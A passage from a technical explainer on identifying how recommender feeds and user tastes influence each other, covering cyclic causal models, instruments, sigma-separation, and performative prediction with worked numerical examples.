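The division works because feedback amplifies both differences by the same factor. The researcher does not need to know the size of the push, and u and v may be correlated, as long as the choice of cities is independent of both.

An instrument for preference can also help. Suppose that getting a new kitchen makes people fonder of cooking and affects their feeds only through that fondness. Dividing the difference in average exposure between people with and without new kitchens by the difference in their average preference then gives b, which is 0.8 here. The researcher can then calculate v for each person as e − 0.8·p and, if u and v are independent, use v as an instrument for exposure.

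An instrument can fail if it affects preference directly. If billboards accompany the bonus and raise people's liking for cooking by 0.2 units on their own, the ratio becomes 0.43. No calculation on the same data would reveal the mistake, so the researcher has to argue from knowledge of the campaign that there was no such effect. An instrument can also fail if the system counteracts it. A recommender that holds cooking at a fixed share of the feed would cancel the bonus and leave the ratio's denominator close to zero.

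The estimate also depends on when preference and exposure are measured. In the earlier example, where taste takes weeks to adjust, a survey after four weeks would show preference up by 0.12 and exposure up by about 1.10. The ratio would be 0.11, a little over a third of the true effect.

A less obvious problem arises when some users are easier to influence than others. Suppose a is 0.1 for half of the users and 0.5 for the other half, so the average is still 0.3. The same bonus raises exposure more for the second group, because their tastes respond more and their feeds then respond to those tastes. The ratio therefore gives the second group more weight and comes to 0.34. With positive feedback, an instrument tends to overstate the average influence when users differ in this way.

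### Traffic shocks on Amazon

Platform logs sometimes contain unplanned instruments. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, searched for them on Amazon. They wanted to know how many of the page visits that came from clicks on the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought" would have happened without the list. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might otherwise have searched for a hat.

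The study's data covered nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. The study used sudden bursts of visits to a product's page as an instrument, where each burst was at least five times the product's usual traffic. A burst of this kind followed the author George Saunders's appearance on a television comedy show to promote a new book. But a television appearance may also raise interest in the author's older books, which Amazon recommends on the same page, in which case the burst is not a valid instrument.

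Sharma and colleagues therefore checked how many people reached the recommended products directly, by searching or browsing. They kept a burst only if, over the preceding week and the day of the burst, those direct visits varied by no more than 30% of the size of the burst. Of 4,774 bursts, 4,314 passed.

Dividing the extra clicks on recommendations by the extra visits gave a rate of about 3%. At that rate, the traffic before each burst would have produced only about a quarter of the clicks actually made on the recommendations. For the other three quarters, people would probably have reached the same pages another way. Sharma and colleagues then extended the estimate to all of Amazon's recommendations, which brought in about 30% of page visits, and concluded that they caused roughly 8% of visits. A randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site had found a similar effect: recommendations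 raised page views per user by 5–9%.

The check on direct visits can miss a rise in demand, because direct visits can stay flat if a visitor who arrives for one Saunders book and already wants another clicks the convenient link instead of searching. This would make the estimate of a quarter too high, which strengthens the conclusion that most clicks would have happened anyway. The estimate also applies only to visitors who came during bursts, and e-books were overrepresented among the products.

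For research on preference change, the study's method is more useful than its results. The study measured clicks on a single day, and a click on a recommended book is weak evidence of whether a person's taste has changed. The list was also the same for everyone who viewed the page, so it did not adapt to the individual visitor. A study of influence could use the same kind of burst, but it would have to survey the visitors about their tastes weeks later.

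### Non-Gaussian influences

The rival models in the table have the same variances and covariance, but they can differ in other features of the data. In the model with a = 0, the outside influence on preference is preference itself, and the outside influence on exposure is e − 1.009·p. Both quantities are mixtures of the true u and v. They are uncorrelated, but Ni cites a theorem that two such mixtures can be fully independent only if u and v are Gaussian.

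Suppose a few users have u = 10, perhaps because they have just trained as chefs. They settle at a preference of 13.2 and an exposure of 10.5. The rival model predicts an exposure of 13.3 at that preference, so their actual exposure is about 2.75 units lower on average than predicted. If the outside influences on exposure were unrelated to taste, people with extreme tastes would not share this shortfall, so the researcher can reject the rival model.

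In 2008 Lacerda and co-authors developed LiNG, a method that uses this kind of information to narrow the possible cyclic models to a small set. For two variables, the set contains the true model and a version with each equation solved for the other variable, which gives a = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and b = 1/0.3 = 3.33. The second model has a loop gain of 4.17 and would not settle, so the researcher can rule it out because the observed loop has settled.

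This last step can fail if the loop gain is negative. For the viewer who quickly tires of cooking, with a = −1.5 and b = 1, the backward version has a = 1 and b = −0.67. If taste and exposure adjust gradually, both versions settle, so the researcher couldn't tell whether cooking videos attract this viewer or put them off.

The method also needs linear equations and independent influences, at most one of them Gaussian. Ni warns that hidden common causes and measurement error add further components to the mixtures, and that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information about direction in a realistic sample. In surveys of taste, a five-point answer scale also makes the answers non-Gaussian however the underlying tastes are distributed, so part of the apparent evidence might come from the questionnaire.

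### Comparing environments

Suppose two countries have similar users and the same recommender, but promotions and new uploads vary more from feed to feed in the second, where v has a variance of 2 instead of 1. The variance of exposure is then 1.731 higher in the second country, and the covariance of exposure with preference is 0.519 higher. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance gives 0.519/1.731 = 0.3. Selection contributes the same amount in both countries, so subtracting removes it.

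This shortcut works only if the researcher knows that u varies equally in both places. The 2015 backShift method, by Rothenhäusler and co-authors, allows shifts of unknown size in every variable, and even hidden common causes of u and v if they act the same way everywhere. According to Dadgostari and Nazemi, it needs at least three environments. For the feed, three environments give nine variances and covariances, enough to match the nine unknowns: a, b, the variances of u and v, their covariance, and two extra variances in each environment after the first. As with non-Gaussian noise, a backward solution remains, and the researcher needs the loop gain to rule it out.

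The environments must differ only in the outside influences. Countries don't meet this condition if the platform tunes its recommender separately for each one, since b would then differ too. The shifts in u and v must also be unrelated to each other. Comparing December with March would break this condition if the holidays both made people keener on cooking and led creators to upload more recipes.

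### Setting variables by experiment

An experiment that sets exposure directly measures a, but it gives no information about b, since the feed no longer responds to anyone.

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer worked out in 2012 which sets of experiments determine every effect in a linear cyclic model, even with hidden common causes. Their *pair condition* requires that, for each ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first and leaves the second free to respond. The feed has two ordered pairs, so identifying both effects takes one experiment that sets exposure and another that sets preference.

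A researcher can't set a person's lasting taste for cooking, but can create artificial accounts that behave as if they had a given taste and record what the feed shows them. This measures b only to the extent that the accounts behave like real users with that taste. The question of how far a feed changes people concerns a, which the experiment on exposure is enough to measure.

### What the graph of a loop shows

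Researchers who work with acyclic models often don't assume linear equations. They work out which effects the data identify from the graph, using *d-separation*, a rule for reading independences off an acyclic graph. Under this rule, each path between two variables is either open or blocked. Recording a common cause blocks the path through it, as when Cheryl compares days with the same potassium level. Recording a middle step in a chain of causes also blocks the path, while recording a common effect of two variables opens one.

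D-separation can give wrong answers in a nonlinear cycle. For example, four variables might form a cycle in which taste affects clicks, clicks affect the system's estimate of taste, the estimate affects what the feed shows, and the feed affects taste. The estimate depends on taste only through clicks, and taste depends on the estimate only through the feed. D-separation therefore implies that taste and the estimate are independent among people with the same clicks and the same feed.

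Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models*, give a counterexample with this shape. Four variables form a circle, and each is an S-shaped function of the one before it, plus independent noise. Variables on opposite sides of the circle remain dependent even after conditioning on the other two. A researcher who found this dependence might wrongly conclude that the system had some other source of information about taste.

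The dependence comes from solving the loop. The probability of a settled state equals the probability of the outside influences that produce it, multiplied by a correction factor. For a single loop, this factor is 1 minus the product of the slopes around it. If the equations are linear, the slopes are constant, so the factor is the same for everyone and d-separation holds. If they are nonlinear, each slope depends on the current value of a variable, so the factor links the values of all four variables.

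*σ-separation* (sigma-separation) is a more cautious rule that allows for this. Two variables count as members of the same loop if each affects the other, directly or through other variables. Recording a middle step or a common cause now blocks a path only if the path includes an arrow from the recorded variable to a variable outside its loop. The treatment of common effects stays the same. If the equations for every loop have a unique solution, every independence that σ-separation implies holds. However, σ-separation never implies that two members of the same loop are independent, whatever else the researcher records.

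*Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (Forré and Mooij, 2019) later used σ-separation to extend the *do-calculus* to cyclic models. The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting a statement about an intervention as a statement about ordinary data. The first lets an analyst add or drop an observation, the second replace an intervention with an observation, and the third add or drop an intervention. Each rule applies only if the graph implies a particular independence.

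For preference and exposure, the second rule lets us replace P(p | do(e)) with P(p | e) only if people with the same exposure have the same distribution of preferences whether the feed or an experimenter set that exposure. This fails in the loop, where people with an exposure of 2 have an average preference of 1.34 if the feed set it, because the feed does so partly according to their taste, but 0.6 if an experimenter set it. The third rule fails as well, because exposure affects preference.

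Forré and Mooij give a rule of thumb that observational data alone do not identify effects between two variables in the same loop. Instruments can still identify these effects because they use assumptions beyond the graph. The calculation of 0.395/1.316 assumed linear equations, whereas the do-calculus assumes nothing about the form of the equations.

The effect of a cause outside the loop is easier to identify, often with the usual methods. Dadgostari and Nazemi give an example in which a treatment directly raises an outcome by one unit, and the outcome and another variable form a loop with a gain of 0.3. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. A common cause of treatment and outcome raises the unadjusted estimate to 2.14, but adjusting for that cause recovers 1.43. A researcher could estimate the effect of a cooking course on taste this way, including the feed's amplification, if the data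 recorded why people took the course.

These rules may miss some effects that are identifiable from the graph. Forré and Mooij do not claim that their procedure for finding identifiable effects is complete, and Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs*, note that nobody had yet proved the cyclic do-calculus complete.

Ferreira and Assaad also show that grouping variables can create a loop that the detailed graph does not have. Suppose January's feed affects February's taste, which affects March's feed. A researcher who merges all months into one variable for the feed and one for taste will draw arrows both ways between them. Ferreira and Assaad specify conditions under which such a cycle between cause and outcome makes the causal effect impossible to identify from the grouped graph. The effect might still be identifiable from the monthly graph,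 so a researcher with monthly data has good reason to keep the months separate.

### When preference is out of sight

So far the researcher has measured preference exactly. In practice, researchers see clicks, watch time or survey answers, which may respond to exposure even when taste stays the same. Suppose clicks follow the earlier equation c = p + 0.5·e. A researcher who sets exposure in an experiment would find that clicks rise by 0.8 for each extra unit, 0.3 because taste changes and 0.5 because there are more videos to click on. A feed with no influence on taste would produce the same result if clicks were c = p + 0.8·e. Clicks alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even in a perfect experiment on exposure.

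Dadgostari and Nazemi prove a much more general version of this. They suppose that the researcher sees the variables of a linear loop only through unknown sensors, each of which may mix several variables. With two or more variables and no experiments, every stable set of effects then fits the data equally well. In one of their examples, two variables p and e affect each other with strength t, which is between 0 and 1. The first sensor shows p − t·e and the second shows e − t·p. Whatever the value of t, the sensors then show just the two independent outside influences, so the researcher cannot tell a strong loop from a weak one.

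Most of the methods above do not solve this problem. Non-Gaussian noise removes the ambiguity among the rival models in the earlier table, but it does not separate the sensors from the loop. Shifts between environments do not separate them either, even if the researcher knows the sizes of the shifts. An experiment that replaces the usual causes of a variable does help when combined with pushes of known size on the variables. For two variables that affect each other, replacing the causes of just one is enough. A platform could do this for exposure by giving people a feed that ignores their taste. But the proof's main route also requires a push of known size on preference, and it is hard to see how anyone could calibrate a push on something they cannot measure.

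Growth in exposure is evidence of a loop through behaviour, which may or may not pass through preference. In the running example, a bonus that immediately adds one unit of exposure eventually adds 1.316 units, so the researcher can calculate the loop gain of 0.24 from exposure alone. Real feeds respond to clicks, however. If the feed follows e = 0.8·c + v and taste never changes, the extra videos still bring extra clicks, which bring more videos, and the initial increase in exposure grows by a factor of 1.67.

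Dadgostari and Nazemi note that knowledge of the sensors can also remove the ambiguity. For a feed, this means finding a measure that exposure can affect only by changing taste. Asking someone what they cooked last weekend comes closer to this than counting their clicks, although a video might have given them the recipe without changing how much they like cooking.

### The cost in sample size

With a finite sample, strong feedback makes some quantities hard to estimate even when unlimited data would identify them. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that the errors of their method for recovering a whole loop shrink with the square root of the sample size, as usual, but tend to be larger when the loop gain is high. This is because the loop amplifies influence by a factor of 1/(1 − gain), which is more sensitive to errors in the gain when the gain is close to 1. Overestimating the gain by 0.01 moves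 this factor from 1.316 to 1.333 when the gain is 0.24, but from 10 to 11.1 when the gain is 0.9.

For an instrument, the size of the push matters most. Suppose half of the people in a study receive a push of one unit, and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.05 for a, enough to distinguish 0.3 clearly from zero. The study would need about 920 people. With a push of 0.1 units, which users might barely notice, it would need about 92,000. Positive feedback helps because it enlarges the push. Without the feed's response, the first study would need 1,600 people. These figures assume an exact measure of preference, and a noisy survey would raise them all.

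The table below shows what each kind of data identifies in a linear loop between preference and exposure. Except in the last two rows, it assumes that the researcher can measure preference directly and that the loop has settled.

| Data available | Effect identified | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One survey and average exposure, Gaussian influences | Neither a nor b; a lies between 0 and 0.67 in the running example | For the range: independent influences, no negative effects, loop gain below 1 |
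| The same data, non-Gaussian influences | a and b | Independent influences, accurate measurement, a loop gain that rules out the backward model |
| An instrument for exposure | a; also the closed-loop effect if the size of the push is known | The instrument affects preference only through exposure |
| Three or more environments | a and b | Only the outside influences differ, and their shifts are unrelated; a loop gain that rules out the backward model |
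| An experiment that sets exposure | a | People respond to the assigned feed as they would to an ordinary one |
| Separate experiments that set exposure and preference | a and b | Someone can actually set preference, or imitate it well |
| A recorded cause outside the loop, such as a cooking course | The total effect of that cause on preference, including feedback | The data record the common causes of the course and taste |
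| Clicks with an unknown link to preference, no experiment | Neither a nor b | |
| Clicks with an unknown link to preference, and an experiment that sets exposure | The effect of exposure on clicks, but not a | |

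## The same loop in performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study this feedback under the name *performative prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes what it predicts. For example, a lender that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a general theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction*. They take the position of a developer who keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced and wants to know whether the retraining will settle and how good the final model will be. The theory can also help measure how much the users have changed, but only under extra conditions.

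### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was bound to fail, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper on election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, retell their argument.

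Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote after a forecast of zero, and each percentage point in the forecast attracts another 0.2 points of support. A forecast of 40% then leads to a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% leads to a result of 50%. Simon showed that an accurate forecast exists whenever the result depends continuously on the forecast. If the result is plotted against the forecast in a square, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

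These economists considered one public forecast of one total. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from recorded features, and it may be too simple to be right about everyone. The developer can then only look for the best available model, and "best" can mean two things when the model affects its own data.

### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues describe the model by its parameters, θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the developer deploys it. They call D the *distribution map*. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. The map does not describe how the model changes the data.

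The running example needs only a very simple recommender, which makes a single prediction m of the average taste for cooking and shows everyone 0.8·m units of cooking videos. Outside influences alone would produce an average taste of 1, and each unit of exposure adds 0.3. The distribution map therefore gives:

mean taste = 1 + 0.3 × 0.8·m = 1 + 0.24m

Suppose the developer can measure tastes exactly and retrains by minimising the squared error, so the best prediction is the mean of the latest data. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 1, then 1.24, 1.298 and 1.311, and the predictions settle at 1.316. This is also the cyclic model's solution for u = 1 and v = 0. While a version of this recommender is in use, exposure does not change with taste, so the loop is open. The developer closes it by retraining, which sets m equal to the mean taste.

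The value 1.316 is a *performatively stable* model, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A developer can check for stability by collecting fresh data, refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own deployment produces. Checking for optimality is much harder, because data from one deployment do not show what would happen under another.

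### Why retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants. The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data distribution changes with the model. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε apart. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two constants, β and γ, describe the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the model changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit, and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ as the model changes.

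If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges from any starting point to a unique stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. When two deployed models are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, the minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so the result follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem.

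For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so ε must be below 1. In the running example, ε equals the loop gain, 0.24, so each round of retraining removes 76% of the remaining error. A loop gain of −0.24 would give the same ε, because distances have no sign. The condition therefore requires a loop gain between −1 and 1, as in the cyclic model when taste and exposure are updated alternately in full steps.

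Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In one example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to y·θ, which is linear in θ for any fixed y. Unless the model starts at zero, repeated retraining makes it jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

### Learning and steering

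In the running example so far, the stable model is also optimal, because the recommender affects only the average taste and can predict that average correctly. Suppose now that cooking videos also make people's tastes more alike, so that the variance of taste is 1 − 0.2m. The mean squared error after deployment is then:

loss = (1 − 0.2m) + (1 + 0.24m − m)²

The first term is the spread of tastes around their mean, and the second is the squared error in predicting the mean. Retraining still settles at 1.316, since the best fit to any given data is still their mean. But the loss is lowest at 1.489:

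| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.316 | 1.489 |
| Mean taste after deployment | 1.316 | 1.357 |
| Variance of taste | 0.737 | 0.702 |
| Mean squared error | 0.737 | 0.720 |

The optimal model overstates the mean taste by 0.13, yet its total error is lower because the extra cooking videos make users more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this kind of change into two parts. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, and *steering* means changing the data so that a lower loss becomes possible. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has an error of 0.767, compared with 0.737 for the stable model. But deploying the optimal model changes users' tastes, which lowers its error by 0.047 and more than makes up for the poorer fit.

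Steering can also reduce a model's error when the outcome is a yes or a no, without any special assumption about variance. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which also applies to clicks. Suppose one group of viewers would click on a cooking video 70% of the time and another group 30% of the time. The prediction for each group moves its click rate away from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. The stable model predicts 75% for the first group, and 75% of them click. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% click. Its prediction is too high, but its squared error is lower because clicks are easier to predict when the rate is further from 50%. The second group's rates mirror the first's, so steering pushes the two groups' click rates further apart.

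A developer who only retrains on logged data will not find the optimal model, because every alternative to the stable model looks worse on the stable model's data. Live tests instead compare models by how well they perform once deployed, so a company that keeps the winners could end up steering its users without anyone intending it.

A developer searching for an optimal model can rule out many bad models without deploying them. After each deployment, the developer can compute how any other model would perform on the current data. If they know the sensitivity, they can also bound how well that model could perform on the data its own deployment would produce. How much a platform can gain from steering depends on its *performative power*, its ability to change what its users do.

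### Abrupt responses and strong feedback

Small changes in a model sometimes have large effects, especially when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps for students whose predicted chance falls just below a cutoff. Schools often use such cutoffs to decide who gets extra help. In an extreme version, a model makes one prediction between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists.

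Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Computer scientists do not expect an efficient method for either problem.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. In the cutoff example, if the developer refits the model to all past data instead of only the latest batch, the predictions approach 0.5 and the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. No fixed prediction beats 0.5 on the pooled data, so the mixture of these models is approximately stable.

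Their theorem covers any *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A mixture of the models that such an algorithm has deployed becomes stable, however people respond. The proof is short because no regret and stability have nearly the same definition. Having no regret means that no fixed model would have done better on the observed data, and a statistical argument extends this to the distributions the data came from.

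Deployments are often scarcer than data. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a second paper by Farina and Perdomo, reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly d·log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is how far the mixture may be from perfect stability. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this comes to about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, while the no-regret method might need a thousand or more. For a recommender with a billion parameters, the bound exceeds a billion deployments. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in this method's mixture gives a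 single stable model.

Developers can also make retraining converge by changing the loss. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models in which the average outcome is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the prediction, as in 1 + 0.24m. If the multiple is 1.5, ordinary retraining diverges. If the developer adds a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, which halves every update, the predictions settle at 2 and the average taste settles at 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Retraining then converges even though the recommender has quadrupled the average taste, so convergence is not evidence of weak influence.

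Data from outside the loop have a similar effect. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix data that respond to the model with data that do not. If half of the training data came from people whom the recommender could not affect, a loop gain of 1.5 would act like one of 0.75, and retraining would converge. But if the outside data drift, for instance with the seasons, the stable model keeps moving and retraining lags behind it. The more the stable model moves in total, the greater the cumulative loss from this lag.

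### Estimating the feedback from three models

Data from a settled loop do not in general identify the strength of influence, but the path toward equilibrium contains more information. Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough in the simple case above. In the running example, three consecutive predictions are 1, 1.24 and 1.2976. The second change divided by the first is 0.0576/0.24 = 0.24, which is the loop gain. If the developer also knows that the recommender shows 0.8 units of cooking per unit of predicted taste, the effect of exposure on taste is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. Once retraining has settled, both changes are zero, so their ratio is undefined.

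The method assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If a popular cooking show raised everyone's taste by 0.05 just before the third model, the estimated loop gain would be 0.45, nearly twice the true value. Hardt notes that when the fixed signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback unless we know more about how they vary.

### Users who remember earlier models

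The basic distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice always produces the same data. It describes lasting preferences poorly, because they depend on months or years of earlier exposure. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the new distribution depend on both the current model and the previous distribution. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this version as a decision process in which the current distribution is the state and the choice of model is the action.

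In one of their examples, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its full response in each round. Suppose tastes in cooking move a tenth of the way, and the average taste and the prediction both start at 1. The average taste is then 1.024 after one round and 1.046 after two, and retraining still ends at 1.316. But the first change is only 0.024, so a developer who assumed that tastes respond fully within one round would underestimate the loop gain by a factor of ten.

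Hardt's ratio is wrong in the opposite direction. The second change divided by the first is 0.924, which a developer who didn't know about the memory would read as very strong feedback. Extrapolating from the three models still gives the correct final value of 1.316. A developer can therefore use the path of retraining to predict where the loop will settle, yet badly misjudge how strongly the system influences people.

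Memory can also prevent convergence. In another example, the outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the previous outcome plus 0.6 times the prediction. Without the memory term, retraining would settle at 2.5. With it, the retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the previous one and outcomes grow without limit.

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a stricter condition, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits how strongly the next distribution responds to both the previous distribution and the model. For squared error, ε must be below 0.5. This condition is often stronger than necessary. For example, it excludes the slowly changing tastes above, which carry over nine tenths of their previous value, even though retraining converges for them.

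Developers can instead wait until users have adjusted before retraining, which takes more rounds of deployment but can take fewer retrainings. Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of loan applicants based on the credit records of 18,357 people. Three groups responded to the lender's model at different speeds. Under either approach, the fastest group got about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, after which the gap disappeared.

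For models with memory, Brown and colleagues define the optimal model by its long-run loss, after the population has settled under that model. This is close to the equilibrium in a cyclic SCM. Their definition requires each model to lead to a single settled distribution from any starting point, so it doesn't cover path-dependent tastes such as those Dean and Morgenstern describe.

### Learning the effect of predictions from logs

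A developer may want to know how users would respond to a new model before deploying it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* when logs from an old model are enough to work this out. In their causal graph, a person's features affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction. They want to estimate the average outcome for people with given features if someone sets the prediction to a given value.

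Hidden common causes are less of a problem here than in the feed's ordinary logs, because the platform can record every feature that its model uses. But the model's predictions usually depend only on those features, so everyone with the same features gets the same prediction. Suppose x is a score for past watching, the system predicts a later taste equal to x, and the later taste is on average:

taste = 0.76x + 0.24 × prediction

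Average taste is then exactly x. The model is stable and makes no systematic error, but its logs would look the same if the prediction had no effect and past watching explained everything. Positivity fails because the logs contain no data on what would happen to the same person under another prediction.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the logs become informative:

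- **Randomised predictions.** Suppose the system adds a random number to each prediction, as some methods for protecting privacy do. Among people with the same x, a prediction one unit higher then leads to a taste 0.24 higher. The result holds only for predictions that the old system had some chance of making. Randomising can also be unacceptable, for example if it means giving loan applicants random interest rates.
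- **Overparameterised models.** A model may be more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the system predicts x + 0.1x², so average taste becomes x + 0.024x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of past watching is a straight line and that the two effects add up, the curve can only come from the prediction, and its effect is 0.024/0.1 = 0.24.
- **Discrete predictions.** Suppose the system labels everyone with a score above 5 a cooking fan and shows them more cooking. People just above and just below 5 are nearly alike, so a jump in later taste at that score measures the effect of the label. This requires the direct effect of the score to be smooth. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the analyst must also assume that the effects of the label and the score add up.

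The second condition seems the riskiest for studies of preference. If past watching had a slightly curved direct effect, adding 0.02x² to taste, the estimate would be 0.44 instead of 0.24, and the logs would contain no sign of the error. A complicated model helps only if the analyst has good reason to think that past watching affects people's taste in a simpler way than it affects the model's predictions.

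Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data about income, with simulated effects of predictions added. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the old model's predictions, then tested it on data reflecting the effects of a different deployed model. When none of the three conditions held, using the old model's predictions as an input made the results worse. When any one of them held, the second model still predicted well after the change. The method also requires a log of the deployed model's predictions, which developers do not always keep.

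The causal graph assumes that predictions affect the outcome but not the features. In a feed, this is reasonable for one round at most, because today's outcome becomes part of tomorrow's watch history, which is a feature. The method estimates the total effect of a prediction, so it combines how much exposure the prediction triggers with how strongly that exposure changes the person. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of detecting whether predictions affect outcomes at all.

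### Uncertainty carried from one round to the next

The examples so far ignore sampling error. In practice, a developer retrains on a finite sample, so each new model contains some error. Because the model affects the next round of data, part of that error carries over.

In the running example, the variance of the prediction after many rounds is 1/(1 − g²) times the variance from one round's sampling, where g is the loop gain. The variance is 6% larger with g = 0.24 and 5.3 times as large with g = 0.9. In the second case, a 95% confidence interval based only on the latest sample would contain the stable value about 61% of the time.

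In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive confidence regions that account for the inherited error, both for the model at a given round and for the stable model. Their method must estimate how sensitive the data are to the deployed model, so they make small changes to that model. They tested the method on synthetic data, a simulation based on an educational experiment, and a system that learns which language model should answer each question. In these tests, ordinary confidence regions often missed the stable model, and repeated retraining alone did not fix this.

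Sensitivity to the model also increases the data needed for predictions about individuals. *Conformal prediction* gives a range of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, if new data come from the same process as the old. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when such a range can be valid for the data that arise when a stable model is in use. They measure sensitivity, L, by how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee validity in every environment with that L without sometimes giving a range that includes every possible outcome. If L is below 1, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

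### Comparing the two frameworks

Performative prediction and cyclic SCMs can describe the same equilibrium, but they make different parts of the loop explicit.

| | Performative prediction | Cyclic SCM |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | How deploying a model changes the data | How the loop reaches equilibrium, and what lies behind the outside influences |
| Main intervention | Deploy a chosen model | Replace the equation for any variable, such as exposure |
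| Usual location of the cycle | Between a model and a population, closed by retraining | Within one person, between preference and exposure |
| Memory | None in the basic version; the stateful version keeps the previous distribution | None at a single equilibrium; models of change over time add it |
| Changed preferences or changed behaviour | Distinguishes them only if the data include a measure of preference | Represents them separately, but still needs data that can tell them apart |
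| Changed user base | Treats it as one more change in the data, unless the model tracks groups | Needs an extra equation for who joins and who leaves |

The last two rows matter most for research on preference change. Suppose a developer finds that average clicks on cooking videos follow 1 + 0.24m, so raising the prediction m from 0 to 1 raises average clicks from 1 to 1.24. People may have come to like cooking more, or their tastes may have stayed the same while the feed gave them more cooking videos to click on. Or perhaps no individual user changed, but some users left. If half of the users were cooking fans with 2 clicks each and the rest had none, the average would reach 1.24 if enough of the others left to raise the fans' share to 62%.

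For average clicks, the distribution map is the same in all three cases, so a developer who only wants to predict next month's clicks has no reason to distinguish them. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models the third case. Groups of users grow or shrink depending on how accurate the model is for them, while the data within each group stay the same. This is a special case of the stateful framework. The two-equation cyclic model of the feed leaves out people who join or leave, so a researcher who fitted it only to the users who remained could mistake a change in membership for influence.

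The two frameworks can also be combined. The distribution map can take the recommender's responsiveness, b, as its input and return the settled distribution of tastes. The cyclic SCM then describes the per-user loop that produces this distribution. A researcher can use the SCM's equations to predict how an untried value of b would change the spread of tastes, as in the earlier example of halving b. The prediction will be wrong if the equations are wrong, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when data are scarce, even an imperfect model of the map can lead to a better solution than a model-free search.

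Performative prediction works better when the main concern is a large model's accuracy under repeated retraining. It needs no theory of the users, and its guarantees can cover models with many parameters. It suits the shared-model loop of an AI assistant, where a provider trains each new version on reactions to the last one. A cyclic SCM is more useful for asking how a person's tastes would change if certain content were capped or the feed stopped adapting. It also suits outside researchers, who can sometimes change what people see but cannot deploy a platform's models.

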